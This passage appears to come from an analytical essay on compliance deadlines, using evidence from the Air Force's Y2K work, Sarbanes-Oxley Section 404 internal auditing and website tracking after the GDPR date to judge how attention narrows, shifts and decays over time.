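The best evidence of distortion comes from inside the Y2K programme. The Air Force had sorted its systems into four categories by importance, but senior leaders would not accept risk in any of them. The National Research Council describes how headquarters staff spent weeks writing twice-weekly reports on unfinished items, most of them in the lowest category. One official had to phone the people who ran such systems to ask about their progress. They replied that if a system broke, they would use pencil and paper and nobody would notice.

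The programme also spread from computers to anything that might contain a chip with a date in it, so staff checked refrigerators, sprinklers and traffic lights. One logistics unit spent months on an inventory that included checking whether a Toyota Land Cruiser was Y2K compliant, and one of its members said, "I wasted 10 months of my life". The Air Force's communications agency estimated that the programme had led to changes in up to half of the computing equipment on the inventory, but in only 2% to 5% of the other items.

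The Air Force would have done better to work down the list in order of importance and stop sooner near the bottom. It already had the categories, and its technical staff argued for using them. Their complaints are not neutral evidence, and nobody could have known the 2% to 5% figure in advance, but the Air Force could have seen at the time that a system with a pencil-and-paper substitute could wait.

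The deadline was only part of the reason the Air Force refused to accept any risk. Other causes included alarming press coverage, pressure from Congress and fear of lawsuits. Staff had orders to show "due diligence", which nobody had defined, and many took this to mean investigating every fault anyone could think of. The deadline probably made commanders more fearful, because they knew exactly which day everyone would see whether they had failed.

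### Whether the threat was real

When so little went wrong, many people concluded that Y2K had never been a serious threat. If they were right, the agencies put off useful work for nothing.

The share of the main agencies' critical systems that were ready for 2000 rose from 21% in May 1997 to 99.9% in December 1999. GAO found that most of the failures over the New Year were minor. A ground station that processed data from an intelligence satellite failed, and the Defense Department did not fully restore it until 3 January. A system that warns of dangerous winds near the ground stopped working at eight sites for about two hours, which could have affected flights if the weather had been severe. In Oregon, some welfare and child support payments were a day late.

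This count is probably too low because the government could not make private companies report their problems. That January, GAO told Congress that Koskinen had said some companies were probably having "computer glitches" without mentioning them.

The quiet New Year does not show whether the repairs were necessary, because a repaired system and one that never had a fault would both have worked normally on 1 January. Organisations that had not made repairs provide better evidence. By mid-February 2000, Medicare's contractors had received at least 50,475 claims from 872 senders for treatment dated 1900 or 2099. The Medicare agency traced most of these claims to doctors, hospitals and other providers that had not upgraded their systems.

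So date faults were real, and unrepaired systems failed roughly as programmers had predicted. The consequence here was returned paperwork, far milder than the disasters described in the press. But the same fault inside Medicare or the IRS could have affected far more people than a fault in one doctor's billing software. The charge of exaggeration is much stronger against the search for faulty chips than against the repair of large databases, and those repairs caused most of the delays to the projects on Walker's list.

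### Which benefits lasted

The repairs also helped with work that had no deadline. According to Koskinen, no federal agency had a complete inventory of its computer systems before Y2K, and agencies had to make one to find what needed repair. The State Department wrote test plans that it expected to reuse, and the Customs Service promised to manage other projects as strictly as its Y2K work. In August 1998, the Secretary of Defense told senior leaders to treat Y2K as a major threat to military readiness, and the Defense Department considered this a turning point.

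Companies may have benefited too. A 2006 article in *Management Science*, cited in the National Academies Press volume, found that companies that had invested heavily in technology before 2000 were better placed to do business online afterwards. It is hard to say how much of that was due to Y2K, since well-managed companies might have done both anyway.

So a task with a fixed deadline can help with ongoing duties as well as take time from them. But an inventory or a test plan helps only if someone keeps using it. GAO also relied largely on agencies' own accounts of what they had learned, and did not check whether those accounts were accurate.

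The Air Force inventory began to go out of date almost at once. An official who had often updated it daily or weekly before the rollover had not updated it since, according to the National Academies Press volume. Another database, which linked systems to the missions they supported, had no permanent owner. Several offices agreed that it was needed, but none had set aside staff to maintain it.

This is decay, because an organisation goes on buying, changing and retiring machines and software after the repairs are finished.

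The National Research Council attributes much of the loss to how the Air Force organised the work. The Air Force had relied on a temporary office and funding, and had not decided who would take over the policies, funding and requirements when the office closed. People who had not worked on Y2K saw little reason to continue because, as far as they could tell, nothing had happened.

The Air Force's software testing laboratory did better. The group that ran it had expanded it for Y2K, still used it and planned to test software there before bases could install it. Unlike the database, the laboratory had an owner with a use for it. Staff at one headquarters had similarly concluded that nobody would keep the information in the inventories up to date unless it was useful to them.

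Senior attention also faded. In September 2000, GAO concluded that the government had not sustained the focused leadership it had given to Y2K, and suggested that Congress create a chief information officer for the whole government. The E-Government Act of December 2002 set up an office with many of that officer's functions, and GAO counts its suggestion as substantially implemented.

That is a lasting change, but Y2K may not have contributed much to it. It came three years later, after the attacks of September 2001 had given the government a new reason to protect its infrastructure.

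Evidence about the longer term is limited. The National Research Council held its workshop with Air Force staff in April 2000, and GAO published its review five months later. Both saw that some habits were already disappearing, but it was too early to know which of the others would last several years.

### Windowing and the year 2020

The most thorough repair was to store every year with four digits. This meant changing the database, every program that used it and often the systems of other organisations that exchanged data with it. Windowing was quicker because it left the stored dates unchanged.

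The programmer chooses a pivot, for example 20. The program reads any number below the pivot as a year in the 2000s, and any other number as a year in the 1900s:

- 00 is 2000
- 19 is 2019
- 20 is 1920
- 99 is 1999

A program with this rule handles the change from 1999 to 2000 correctly and works for another 20 years. On 1 January 2020 it reads the year as 1920, which is the original fault again. The programmer could have gained another 20 years by choosing 40 as the pivot, but the program would then have read a birth year of 1930 as 2030.

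Windowing was often a sensible choice because it took less time and disturbed fewer systems, and many of the programs would be out of use long before 2020. One Air Force unit that had used it found that a commercial testing tool kept reporting its two-digit years as faults, though the unit already knew about them. But after a windowing repair, someone had to remember that the program had a pivot, and move the pivot or replace the program in time.

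When 2020 arrived, news reports blamed old windowing repairs for a small number of failures. The best known was in New York City, where parking meters stopped accepting cards on 1 January. That example is doubtful, because the supplier blamed an expired security setting in the payment software. It is also unclear how many windowed programs were still running by then, so a few reported failures are weak evidence of how often organisations forgot the work they had put off.

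To find its remaining windowed programs before 2020, an organisation needed a record of those programs and their pivot years. The Y2K inventories were an obvious place to keep this record, but they would have to be updated for 20 years.

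## What Sarbanes-Oxley drew auditors away from

The Y2K repairs took programmers away from unrelated projects. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act affected internal auditors differently. These employees, who check a company's operations and report to its board, still worked on risk, but many moved to the one risk the law names, that the company's published accounts are wrong.

An internal auditor's usual work also covers computer security, fraud, building projects, foreign offices and compliance with other laws. Suppose an auditor spends three days a year at a foreign factory, checking its safety records, stock and invoices. After the law takes effect, the auditor still spends three days there but checks only the invoices. This is narrowing without displacement, because the auditor spends the same time at the factory. If the company instead cancels the visit so that the auditor can test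 payroll controls at head office, it has both displaced the visit and narrowed the range of risks it checks. Most of the evidence on Section 404 concerns audits that companies put off, so it usually shows both effects.

### A yearly test of the accounts

Section 404 requires the same work every year:

1. Managers identify the accounts where a serious error could arise, and the controls that should prevent or catch it. One common control is a rule that the person who approves a payment can't also record it.
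2. The company writes down how each important control works, tests it and repairs it if it fails.
3. Managers publish their assessment in the annual report. They have to disclose any *material weakness*, a fault that could let a large error into the accounts unnoticed, and they can't call the controls effective if there is one.
4. An outside audit firm tests the controls for itself and publishes its own opinion.

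The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Act created, wrote the rules for outside auditors. Its first standard on control audits required them to test controls over a long enough period to judge whether they were working at the end of the year, so a repair on the last day was too late. Each year's tests also had to provide enough evidence without relying on earlier results. The Institute of Internal Auditors (2005) complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that, as a result, audit firms often tested everything every year. It wanted them to be able to rely partly on earlier results when a control had hardly changed.

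Companies originally expected to have to comply with Section 404 by December 2003, according to Rittenberg and Miller (2005) in *Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Work*. The SEC postponed the date twice, and large companies finally had to comply for fiscal years ending on or after 15 November 2004.

Small companies, broadly those with less than $75 million of shares in public hands, received one postponement after another. Their managers had to start making assessments for fiscal years ending from 15 December 2007. The SEC kept putting off the outside auditor's part until July 2010, when Congress permanently exempted these companies from it in the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law. Any small company that had paid to get ready for the audit had prepared for a date that never came. (The EU has since postponed parts of its AI Act.)

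### How much time it took

Internal auditors did much of the testing. Rittenberg and Miller surveyed 171 heads of internal audit and audit managers in late 2004 and found that internal audit was responsible for ongoing tests at 65% of their companies.

Several surveys measured how much of auditors' time Sarbanes-Oxley took, and most of them came from firms with products or services to sell. Jefferson Wells, an audit firm, ran one with the Institute of Internal Auditors before the first deadline. It had 203 respondents, according to Accounting Today's *Survey*. CFO magazine reported that nearly a third of them spent 70% to 100% of their time on Sarbanes-Oxley, and another 23% spent about half.

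Companies expected the burden to fall quickly. Protiviti, a consulting firm that sells internal audit services, found that 38% of companies had devoted three-quarters of their internal audit time to compliance in the first year. Only 7% expected to do so in the second (*Internal Audit*, Journal of Accountancy, 2006).

The relief came more slowly than Protiviti's respondents had expected. In spring 2006 the Institute of Internal Auditors (2006) invited 1,365 organisations to describe their second year, and 131 replied. Of the 113 that answered a question about time, 63 had given more than half of their internal audit resources to Section 404, and 36 (32%) had given more than three-quarters. In Protiviti's survey, 7% had expected to give that much.

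The two samples differ, so the comparison is rough. Fewer than one in ten of the audit chiefs the institute invited replied, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to. The institute also had an interest in the result, because it represents internal auditors and was asking regulators to make outside firms rely more on its members' work.

### Which audits gave way

In the same survey, 79 of the 131 respondents agreed that Section 404 had diverted their staff from areas of high or moderate risk where an audit would have been worth more to the company, and 30 disagreed. ACL, which sells software to auditors, surveyed 858 auditors in 2006. Compliance Week reported that close to half believed the focus on compliance had affected their ability to do thorough and timely financial, operational and system audits.

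A column in Compliance Week warned that companies were most likely to neglect important but less urgent areas, especially those that auditors cover in rotation. For example, it is easy to postpone an audit of a foreign office for another year if it only happens every third year. The column advised audit chiefs to tell their boards which audits of business processes, foreign operations and legal compliance would not take place. Protiviti later listed computer security, business continuity, remote sites and large construction projects among the audits that departments were returning to, according to *US internal audit focus moving off Sox, says survey*.

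None of these surveys counted the cancelled audits or traced a loss to them, so the evidence that internal auditors moved to Sarbanes-Oxley work is much stronger than the evidence that companies became less safe.

An academic survey by Clune and Fogarty (2005), *The Impact of Section 404 on Internal Auditing*, found a more mixed picture. It covered audit leaders at 78 of the largest US companies and was partly funded by the institute's research foundation. The respondents thought that senior managers now valued internal audit more, and they gave middling to positive answers about their ability to meet their earlier objectives. But they did not agree that Section 404 had helped them plan audits around the company's risks. Clune and Fogarty concluded that Section 404 had "taken the steam out of" wider efforts to do so.

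Attention narrowed within financial reporting too. The scandals that led to the Act involved senior managers overriding controls, unusual transactions and figures that depended heavily on judgement. The Institute of Internal Auditors told the SEC in 2005 that many outside auditors treated every control alike, even those over routine, low-risk transactions. In its 2006 survey, 58% of respondents reported that outside auditors had tested controls that could not have had a material effect on the accounts. Rittenberg and Miller thought companies had been seriously wrong to overlook managers' pay, which had motivated many of the frauds. Only 6% of their respondents had seen pay schemes improve because of Section 404.

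At least one company divided the work differently. John Fraser, who ran internal audit at the Canadian electricity company Hydro One, told Compliance Week that he had used outside consultants for most of the control work because he "didn't want to take our eye off of the big projects". His own staff gave advice and checked the quality of the documents.

Not every company could have done the same, because thousands of them needed the same consultants at once and prices rose. Rittenberg and Miller also pointed out that failing under Section 404 could harm a company so much that the work might itself count as high-risk. Moving auditors to it may then have been reasonable, at least in the first year.

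### A slow return to other risks

Protiviti asked companies several times whether their internal audit departments had "rebalanced", meaning they had returned to their traditional work while keeping up with compliance. In 2005, 10% said they had. By the winter of 2006–07, the share had risen to 24%, according to Canadian Underwriter (2007). American Banker's *SEC Guidance Having Positive Impact on SOX, Protiviti Survey* reported that in early 2008 still only about one in five of 321 respondents had rebalanced, and a further third were partway there.

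The companies judged their own balance, and Protiviti sold services to companies that wanted to change it. But Protiviti had no obvious reason to report such slow progress.

Protiviti's *2013 Sarbanes-Oxley Compliance Survey* (2013) found that compliance costs were rising again and that more companies were handing oversight of compliance work back to internal audit. Protiviti's *Keeping Pace with SOX Compliance* (2014) described a PCAOB alert about control audits as a new hurdle for companies.

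### What companies gained

Companies had accounting controls long before the Act but, according to Rittenberg and Miller, had never tried to identify, document and test all the important ones. Section 404 made them do so by a set date each year and publish the result.

When companies examined their controls for the first report, many found that they had let basic ones lapse. Rittenberg and Miller's respondents said companies had stopped separating duties or regularly reconciling accounts as they cut staff and merged operations. Companies often also had little evidence that their remaining controls worked. Maintaining controls is a continuing duty, but companies had done it less carefully while nobody had to report on it. A report with a deadline brought it back to managers' attention.

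Many of the improvements went beyond paperwork. In the 2004 survey, 71% of respondents reported that their board's audit committee had become more involved and better informed, and 62% reported better controls over unusual entries and the year-end closing of the accounts. Visteon, a car parts supplier, discovered major problems in how it billed Ford, one of its most important customers. One respondent wrote that improvements to computer controls "would not have happened, when it happened" without the Act. Almost half of respondents expected to do more computer auditing in the following year, so Section 404 did not draw effort away from every other risk.

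These are favourable opinions from the people who did the work, and Miller was a partner at Deloitte, which sold help with it. But even in the Institute of Internal Auditors' 2006 survey, which was highly critical of the burden, 99 of 131 respondents also thought that Section 404 had made their financial controls more reliable.

Research on accounting quality also gives the disclosures some support. Several studies have linked material weaknesses to later corrections of the accounts and to less reliable profit figures. However, Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues concluded in 2008 that the link with less reliable figures was due more to mistakes than to deliberate manipulation. If so, the disclosures are more useful as a warning of careless accounting than of the fraud that prompted the law.

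The costs were much higher than companies had predicted. In a survey by a body of financial executives, the average expected cost rose from $1.93 million in January 2004 to $3.14 million in July, and expected staff hours doubled. Of Rittenberg and Miller's respondents, 72% judged the first year had cost more than it was worth. Looking beyond the start-up work, 64% thought the benefits would at least equal the costs, and 43% expected to save half or more in the second year.

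Companies became more efficient at their own part of the work, but 48% of those in the 2006 survey paid no less than before for the outside auditor's attestation. The SEC also found the early costs unexpectedly high, and in 2007 it and the PCAOB changed the rules to reduce them.

### Whether a yearly date keeps a duty alive

Section 404 has kept companies testing their controls for more than twenty years, although Clune and Fogarty expected spending and attention to wane after the first reports. The Air Force's Y2K inventory, by contrast, began to go out of date within months. A company that stopped testing would have no assessment of its controls to put in its next annual report, and the omission would be obvious.

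It is harder to tell whether the tests find what they should. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that later restated (corrected) their accounts because of errors the researchers could trace to weak controls. Every company in the sample therefore had a weakness when it published the wrong figures, and the researchers only had to check whether it had disclosed the weakness at the time.

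Rice and Weber found that only 32.4% of these companies had disclosed a weakness. The others had reported that their controls were effective, and their auditors had agreed. The share that disclosed a weakness also declined over the period. Companies in general were reporting fewer weaknesses in the same years, and part of that trend may have come from worse reporting, even if controls were also improving.

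The sample makes the yearly test look worse than it is because it leaves out companies that found a weakness and repaired it before it could cause an error, which is what the test is for. Rice and Weber warned that the result might not hold for companies that never restated.

Incentives seem to affect disclosure a good deal. Companies were less likely to disclose their weaknesses if they were large, needed to raise money, or paid their auditor more for services other than the audit. They disclosed more often when the auditor had put in more effort, or when the auditor or the managers had recently changed.

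Disclosing weaknesses could also hurt a company. Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu followed 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and 2010. According to the American Accounting Association, 134 of them had reported material weaknesses beforehand and 525 had not, though 314 of the 525 later acknowledged having had them. The companies that had reported weaknesses beforehand were more likely to face penalties after the restatement. A likely reason, described in Global Compliance News' *Study* (2015), is that managers who have disclosed a weakness can't plausibly claim later that they knew nothing about it. So the yearly deadline guarantees that a company will publish a report, but the company may do better by leaving out bad news.

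PCAOB inspectors, who review a selection of audits each year, provide a second check. They record a serious deficiency when the outside auditor did not have enough evidence for its opinion on the accounts, the controls or both. The table shows the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency. The figures for all firms in 2023 and 2024 come from the PCAOB, and the rest come from Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement*. The "Big Four" are the largest audit firms: Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.

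| Year of inspection | All audit firms | Big Four |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 39% | 20% |

In 2025, the Big Four's deficiency rate fell to 8%, or 20 of 256 audits. Two smaller firms did much worse, with 9 of 27 audits deficient at Grant Thornton and 10 of 29 at BDO, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*.

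These rates combine two kinds of audit work, so they do not show how often the control audit alone was inadequate. But the 2025 reports on all six of the largest firms identified faults in testing controls. Accounting Today's *PCAOB releases CAMs guidance for auditors of small firms* (2024) reported that George Botic, a PCAOB board member, had named control audits among the problem areas that "really haven't changed".

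The sudden improvement in 2025 has met with some suspicion. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) observes that progress sped up as the rate neared zero, when one would expect it to slow. EY credits its billion-dollar investment in technology and staff. The PCAOB's mostly new board plans to inspect firms' quality control systems instead of concentrating on faults in particular audits.

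Accounts can be right even when the audit was deficient. The Center for Audit Quality, which speaks for the audit industry, notes that only one of the 312 audits the PCAOB reviewed in 2025 led to a restatement. This is reassuring about the accounts, but less so about the control audits, because a control can be weak for years before an error gets through.

Between 2020 and 2023, the deficiency rate rose by more than half across all firms and more than doubled at the Big Four, although the yearly deadline stayed the same. Some of the rise may be due to stricter inspectors. Either way, the deadline keeps auditors producing opinions, but the quality of those opinions depends on other things.

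### The date and the law's scope

Section 404 covers only controls over financial reporting, so it would have drawn auditors towards the accounts whenever it took effect. The multitask model predicts such a shift even without a deadline, provided that companies suffer for neglecting one kind of control but not the others.

Companies got little relief when the SEC postponed the first deadline because, as Rittenberg and Miller explain, the PCAOB's standard came out in the meantime and added work. In 2007, regulators kept the yearly deadline but let companies and auditors concentrate on fewer controls. About four in ten internal audit departments in Protiviti's 2008 survey had since cut the time they spent on Sarbanes-Oxley. Practice may have helped them too, but the amount of work seems to have mattered more than the date.

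Fear of inspectors also added to auditors' work. Several audit chiefs told the Institute of Internal Auditors that the PCAOB publicly recommended a focus on the largest risks, while its inspectors criticised firms for testing too little. One described the audit firms as "100% focused on surviving a PCAOB audit". This pressure came from how the firms were measured and would have existed without a deadline.

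The first date did have an effect of its own. As it approached, David Bradley, director of risk assessment at the energy company Equitable Resources, told Compliance Week that there was some danger in companies being "so focused on getting Section 404 compliance over the goal line". The PCAOB later attributed the difficulties of the first year partly to the limited time for preparation. The institute's 2006 survey allows a comparison of that year with the next:

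| Answers from the 131 organisations | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed to do only the basics needed to pass, at least for the time being | 95 | 38 |
| Thought more than a quarter of their own documents and tests unnecessary | 81 | 42 |
| Average number of key controls | 824 | 650 |

Some of this improvement would have come without a deadline, because companies were writing down many of their controls for the first time and learning from it. But it's hard to see why so many would have aimed only to pass in the first year unless they were short of time.

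Internal auditors were still diverted from other work after the rush to meet the first deadline ended. The complaints about neglected risks date from the second year, and about four-fifths of departments had still not rebalanced their work in 2008. The law's scope, backed by inspections and penalties, therefore probably caused most of the narrowing in audit work, while the first deadline made it more severe and more wasteful for a year or two. The yearly deadline may also have helped to sustain the narrowing, since it never left departments entirely free to return to other work.

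Small companies could have provided a better test. Until the end of 2007 they were subject to the same law but did not yet have to comply with Section 404, so comparing them with large companies might have separated the effect of the date from that of the scope. But many small companies have no internal audit department, and the surveys mostly reached large companies. Only four of Rittenberg and Miller's 171 respondents worked for companies with sales below $200 million.

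## What happened after the GDPR date passed

Section 404 gives companies a new deadline every year, whereas GDPR had one date, 25 May 2018, and sets no later day on which every organisation must show that it still complies. If effort tends to fall once a deadline has passed, GDPR effort should have fallen after that date.

The EU passed the law in April 2016 and allowed two years for preparation. The end of that period was the start of a lasting duty. Since then, an organisation that handles personal data has had to:

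- answer people who ask what data it holds about them, normally within a month
- correct or delete data when someone has a right to insist on it, and delete data it no longer needs
- report data breaches that put people at risk, within 72 hours of discovering them where feasible
- assess risky uses of data before they begin, and review the assessment when the risk changes.

Some of these duties have time limits, but the limits run from a request or a breach. An organisation with perfect paperwork on 25 May could break the law in July by ignoring a request that arrived in June.

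*The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) describes GDPR as an extension and refinement of a 1995 directive. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2020) points out that websites had needed visitors' consent for most cookies since 2009. The penalties changed much more than the rules did. Maximum fines had typically been between €12,000 and €600,000, depending on the country. GDPR raised the maximum to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The higher fines took effect on the day of the deadline, so it is hard to tell whether organisations were responding to the deadline or the fines.

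### The rush to update privacy policies

From December 2017 to October 2018, Degeling and colleagues (2018), in *We Value Your Privacy … Now Take Some Cookies*, followed the 500 most popular websites in each of the 28 member states, more than 6,500 sites in all. They also recovered older versions of many privacy policies from an internet archive.

Of the sites that already had a privacy policy, 72.6% updated it close to the GDPR date. Half of the sites did so in May 2018, and more than 60% had made no change in 2016 or 2017, although the two-year transition was meant for such updates. Between January and the end of May, the share of sites with a privacy policy rose by 4.9 percentage points, and the share with a cookie notice rose by 16 points. From June to November, the increases were 0.9 and 1.1 points.

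The slowdown probably happened because most of the sites that were going to publish a policy had already done so, rather than because of decay. By the end of May about 85% of the sites had a policy, and a site that has published one doesn't need to publish it again.

There is better evidence here of narrowing. Visitors and regulators see a site's privacy policy and cookie notice first, but Degeling and colleagues found about as much tracking in June, after the deadline, as in January. They found only 37 sites that asked for explicit consent before setting cookies.

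### Tracking fell and then recovered

A commercial website usually runs software from many outside companies, or vendors, that sell its advertising space, count its visitors or supply its videos. Many of these vendors receive personal data, often through *third-party cookies*, small files that let a vendor recognise the same person on different websites. Anyone who loads a page with the right software can detect its vendors, so researchers could measure thousands of sites without the owners' cooperation.

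For *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg scanned 27,303 popular sites 14 times between 23 May and early December 2018, using a connection that appeared to be in France. The average site used 14.5 vendors just before the GDPR date and 12.4 a week later, a fall of about 15%. Roughly three-quarters of the fall had happened by the second scan, on 25–28 May. By December, the average had returned to its starting level. Use of advertising vendors, which regulators had criticised most, fell by 24% in the first week and was still 6% below its old level at the end of the year.

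The scanner never clicked on a consent box, so it counted vendors that were active before the visitor had agreed to anything. Irish and Dutch regulators have said that sites break the law if they contact vendors before getting consent. Some vendors, such as those that host a site's files, may not need consent. Even so, the recovery suggests that compliance got worse, because it can't simply reflect more visitors consenting.

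By the end of the year, sites had restored only a third of the vendor links they had cut by the first week after the GDPR took effect in May. Most of the recovery in links came from vendors the sites had not used before. Sites mostly stuck with their decisions to drop vendors, which is a task that can be finished, but they seem to have been much less strict about the ongoing task of deciding whether each new vendor was worth the risk to visitors' privacy.

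Peukert and colleagues had a larger sample and a longer run of earlier data, covering 110,706 sites from May 2017 to November 2018. They found no sign that sites had begun to contact fewer outside domains before the date. Afterwards, sites aimed at EU visitors contacted 8.1% fewer, but the number then began to rise again much as it had before. Extrapolating this trend, they predicted that these sites would return to their old level after 22 months.

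In the same sample, by contrast, third-party cookies on EU sites fell by 12.8% and stayed lower until the study ended. But tracking may not have fallen as much, because at about this time Google, Microsoft and Facebook were responding to new restrictions on Apple devices by making their cookies appear to come from the website itself. A count of third-party cookies would miss this tracking.

On EU news sites, even the fall in third-party cookies did not last. *The Impact of the GDPR on Content Providers* (Lefrere, Warberg and colleagues, 2022) tracked 909 news and media sites in the EU and the United States from April 2018 to November 2019. The number of third-party cookies began to recover about three months after the GDPR took effect. EU sites eventually set as many for EU visitors as they had before, while US sites continued to set far fewer for EU visitors. News sites depend heavily on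 advertising, which may be why cookies returned there but not in the broader sample. The news study also ended a year later than the broader one, so a recovery had more time to show.

### Sites might have added more trackers without the law

Websites had been using more and more vendors for about two decades before GDPR. A site that returned to its old number by December might therefore still have had fewer than it would have had without the law. Johnson and colleagues estimate that ordinary growth of 6% a year would account for about a fifth of the recovery they saw.

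In *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024) tried to measure this effect by comparing EU websites with others. They counted trackers (vendors' software that collects data about users) on 294 sites from May 2017 to December 2019.

| Average trackers per site | Before GDPR | After GDPR | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU sites | 16.6 | 22.8 | 6.2 |
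| Other sites | 9.3 | 19.4 | 10.1 |

GDPR seems to have reduced the number of trackers on EU sites by about 15%. These sites ended up with more trackers than before the law, but other sites added about four more than they did. If the EU sites had added as many, they would have had 26.7 trackers instead of 22.8. On this measure, the effect had decayed little or not at all by the end of 2019, when EU sites had about three more trackers than the others, compared with seven more before the law.

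The estimate has a wide margin of error, from about one tracker to seven. When Miller and colleagues repeated the analysis on 29,735 sites, the reduction was only about one tracker per site. The estimate also assumes that, without the GDPR, EU sites would have added as many trackers as the other sites did. The two groups had followed similar trends before May 2018, but the other sites started from a much lower level and more than doubled their trackers, so some may have been catching up.

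In *Before and After GDPR*, Sørensen and Kosta (2019) followed 1,250 sites from February to September 2018. The number of outside companies fell on some types of site, but they thought too many influences were at work to identify the cause.

The GDPR probably reduced tracking a little for at least a year and a half, but by much less than it seemed to in the first week, because most of the sharp early fall was temporary. Whether any reduction remained depends on how quickly tracking would have grown without the law, which nobody can observe directly.

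### Companies kept less data

Evidence from inside companies points more clearly to a lasting change. The working paper *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, first issued in February 2024 and revised in February 2026) used records of cloud computing, in which companies rent storage and processing power from a supplier. In response to GDPR, EU companies reduced their data storage by 26% and their data processing by 15% relative to comparable US companies.

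The timing is very different from that in the website studies. A graph in *Firm Responses to the EU's Data Privacy Requirements*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, shows storage declining steadily after the law took effect, with no sudden drop and recovery. Seven quarters after the date, it was about 35% lower. If companies had cleared out old files for the deadline and then returned to their old habits, the gap with US companies would have narrowed.

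Part of the reason may be that the law made data permanently more expensive to hold. A company may later have to find, correct, protect or delete any record it keeps. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the effect was equivalent to a 22% rise in the cost of data, although this added only 0.1% to 0.6% to total production costs. Managers have a reason to avoid that expense even after the deadline is forgotten. By contrast, a website that drops an advertising vendor may lose income every day until it brings the vendor back.

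However, a company could keep fewer records and still ignore requests to see them, so less storage doesn't necessarily mean better compliance. The reduction is also relative to US companies, so the total amount of data stored in Europe may not have fallen.

### The missing fines

Regulators made little use of their new powers at first. A year after the date, the European Commission acknowledged that the law needed stronger enforcement. Johnson and colleagues and Lefrere and colleagues record these large or early fines:

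- In January 2019, the French regulator, CNIL, fined Google €50 million, partly because Google had no valid consent for personalised advertising.
- In December 2020, CNIL fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million over cookies on their own websites. According to Johnson and colleagues, these were the first penalties on websites for breaking the cookie rules.
- In July 2021, Luxembourg's regulator fined Amazon €746 million, and CNIL fined the website of the newspaper *Le Figaro* €50,000 over cookies.
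- In January 2022, CNIL fined Google another €150 million and Facebook €60 million.

Tracking might therefore have recovered in 2018 because websites noticed that regulators were not fining anyone, rather than because they lost interest once the deadline had passed.

An invented example shows what this explanation predicts. Three websites each have a worldwide turnover of €1 billion, so the largest possible fine is €40 million. Each uses some vendors that may break the law, but the sites earn different amounts from EU visitors through those vendors. In May 2018, all three managers put the chance of the maximum fine at 5% a year, which makes the expected cost €2 million a year. By December they have seen no fines and lower their estimate to 0.5%, which reduces the expected cost to €200,000 a year.

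| Visitors from the EU | Yearly income from the vendors | Decision in May | Decision in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | €100,000 | Drop them | Stay without them |
| Some | €1 million | Drop them | Bring them back |
| Most | €10 million | Keep them | Keep them |

Real websites behaved somewhat like this. Johnson and colleagues found that sites with mostly EU visitors cut about half as many vendors as sites with few EU visitors, even though the law exists to protect people in the EU. Lefrere and colleagues found the strongest and longest-lasting cuts among news sites with only a small share of EU visitors. Fading attention does not obviously explain this, because an American newspaper with few European readers had less reason than most to keep thinking about GDPR.

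Peukert and colleagues also looked at 57 sites offering pirated films, music and sport, which regulators would struggle to fine. These sites showed no clear change after the date. This fits the idea that sites responded to the threat of a penalty, but with so few sites the study could easily have missed a moderate fall.

Other evidence supports the enforcement explanation less. If sites were learning from the absence of fines, they should have added vendors back more slowly in countries with strict regulators. They did add back fewer there, but the difference was modest and disappeared when Johnson and colleagues controlled for other features of the sites. This is a weak test, because their measure of strictness came from a survey ten years earlier.

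Vendor numbers also started to recover early. They were lowest one week after the date and then rose, long before anyone could have concluded that regulators would stay inactive. Google searches about GDPR peaked around the deadline and dropped rapidly over the summer, and sites used more vendors when searches were low. Johnson and colleagues suggest that sites may have expected regulators to act when the public was paying attention and complaining. If so, fading attention and weak enforcement are overlapping explanations for the recovery, because sites would have expected less enforcement as attention faded.

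EU sites in Miller and colleagues' sample kept adding trackers throughout 2019, even after CNIL imposed the first large GDPR fine, on Google. But that case was about how Google itself got consent, so the owner of a small news site may not have seen it as a warning.

### Two more deadlines

Johnson and colleagues resumed their scans in January 2020 and continued until June 2021. During this period websites faced two more dates.

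IAB Europe, an advertising trade body, set the first deadline. It had created a widely used system for passing on visitors' consent choices, and it planned to stop supporting the old version on 15 August 2020. Sites that moved to the new version had to review their vendors. Between 10 August and 31 October, the average number of vendors fell by about 7%. Sites that missed the deadline would be left with a system that no longer worked properly, though no regulator was threatening to fine them.

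CNIL set the second date in October 2020, when it published detailed rules on cookies and said it would enforce them from 1 April 2021. Vendor numbers were already falling when CNIL announced its fines against Google and Amazon in December. They levelled off from January to March, then fell by about 3.5% in the four weeks around 1 April, with more than half of that fall in a single week. Many sites seem to have waited for the enforcement date, even after two very large fines.

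The fall in April 2021 was much smaller than the one in May 2018, but the two are not directly comparable. CNIL's rules mattered most to sites with French visitors, while the sample covered sites from all over the EU and beyond. The scans also ended less than three months after the new deadline, so they don't show whether stricter enforcement prevented another recovery.

On balance, weak enforcement explains the return of tracking better than the passing of the date, at least on sites that depend on advertising. The date strongly influenced when sites acted, but how long they kept their changes in place seems to have depended more on what the vendors were worth to them and how likely they thought a fine was. This conclusion rests on comparisons between different kinds of site that may also differ in other ways. A better test would follow similar sites in two countries after the same deadline,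 with one regulator issuing fines from the first month and the other waiting two years.

### What outsiders can check

Nearly all of this evidence concerns websites, because researchers can examine them without permission, for instance by reading a privacy policy or counting the vendors whose code loads before a visitor consents. Most of the duties that took effect on 25 May 2018 are harder to observe.

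Access requests are a partial exception. A researcher can ask the same companies for personal data every year and record how many answer on time. The website studies did not do this, so they don't show whether companies answered more slowly or carelessly over time. Even a prompt reply can be hard to judge, since the person who receives it usually doesn't know what the company has left out.

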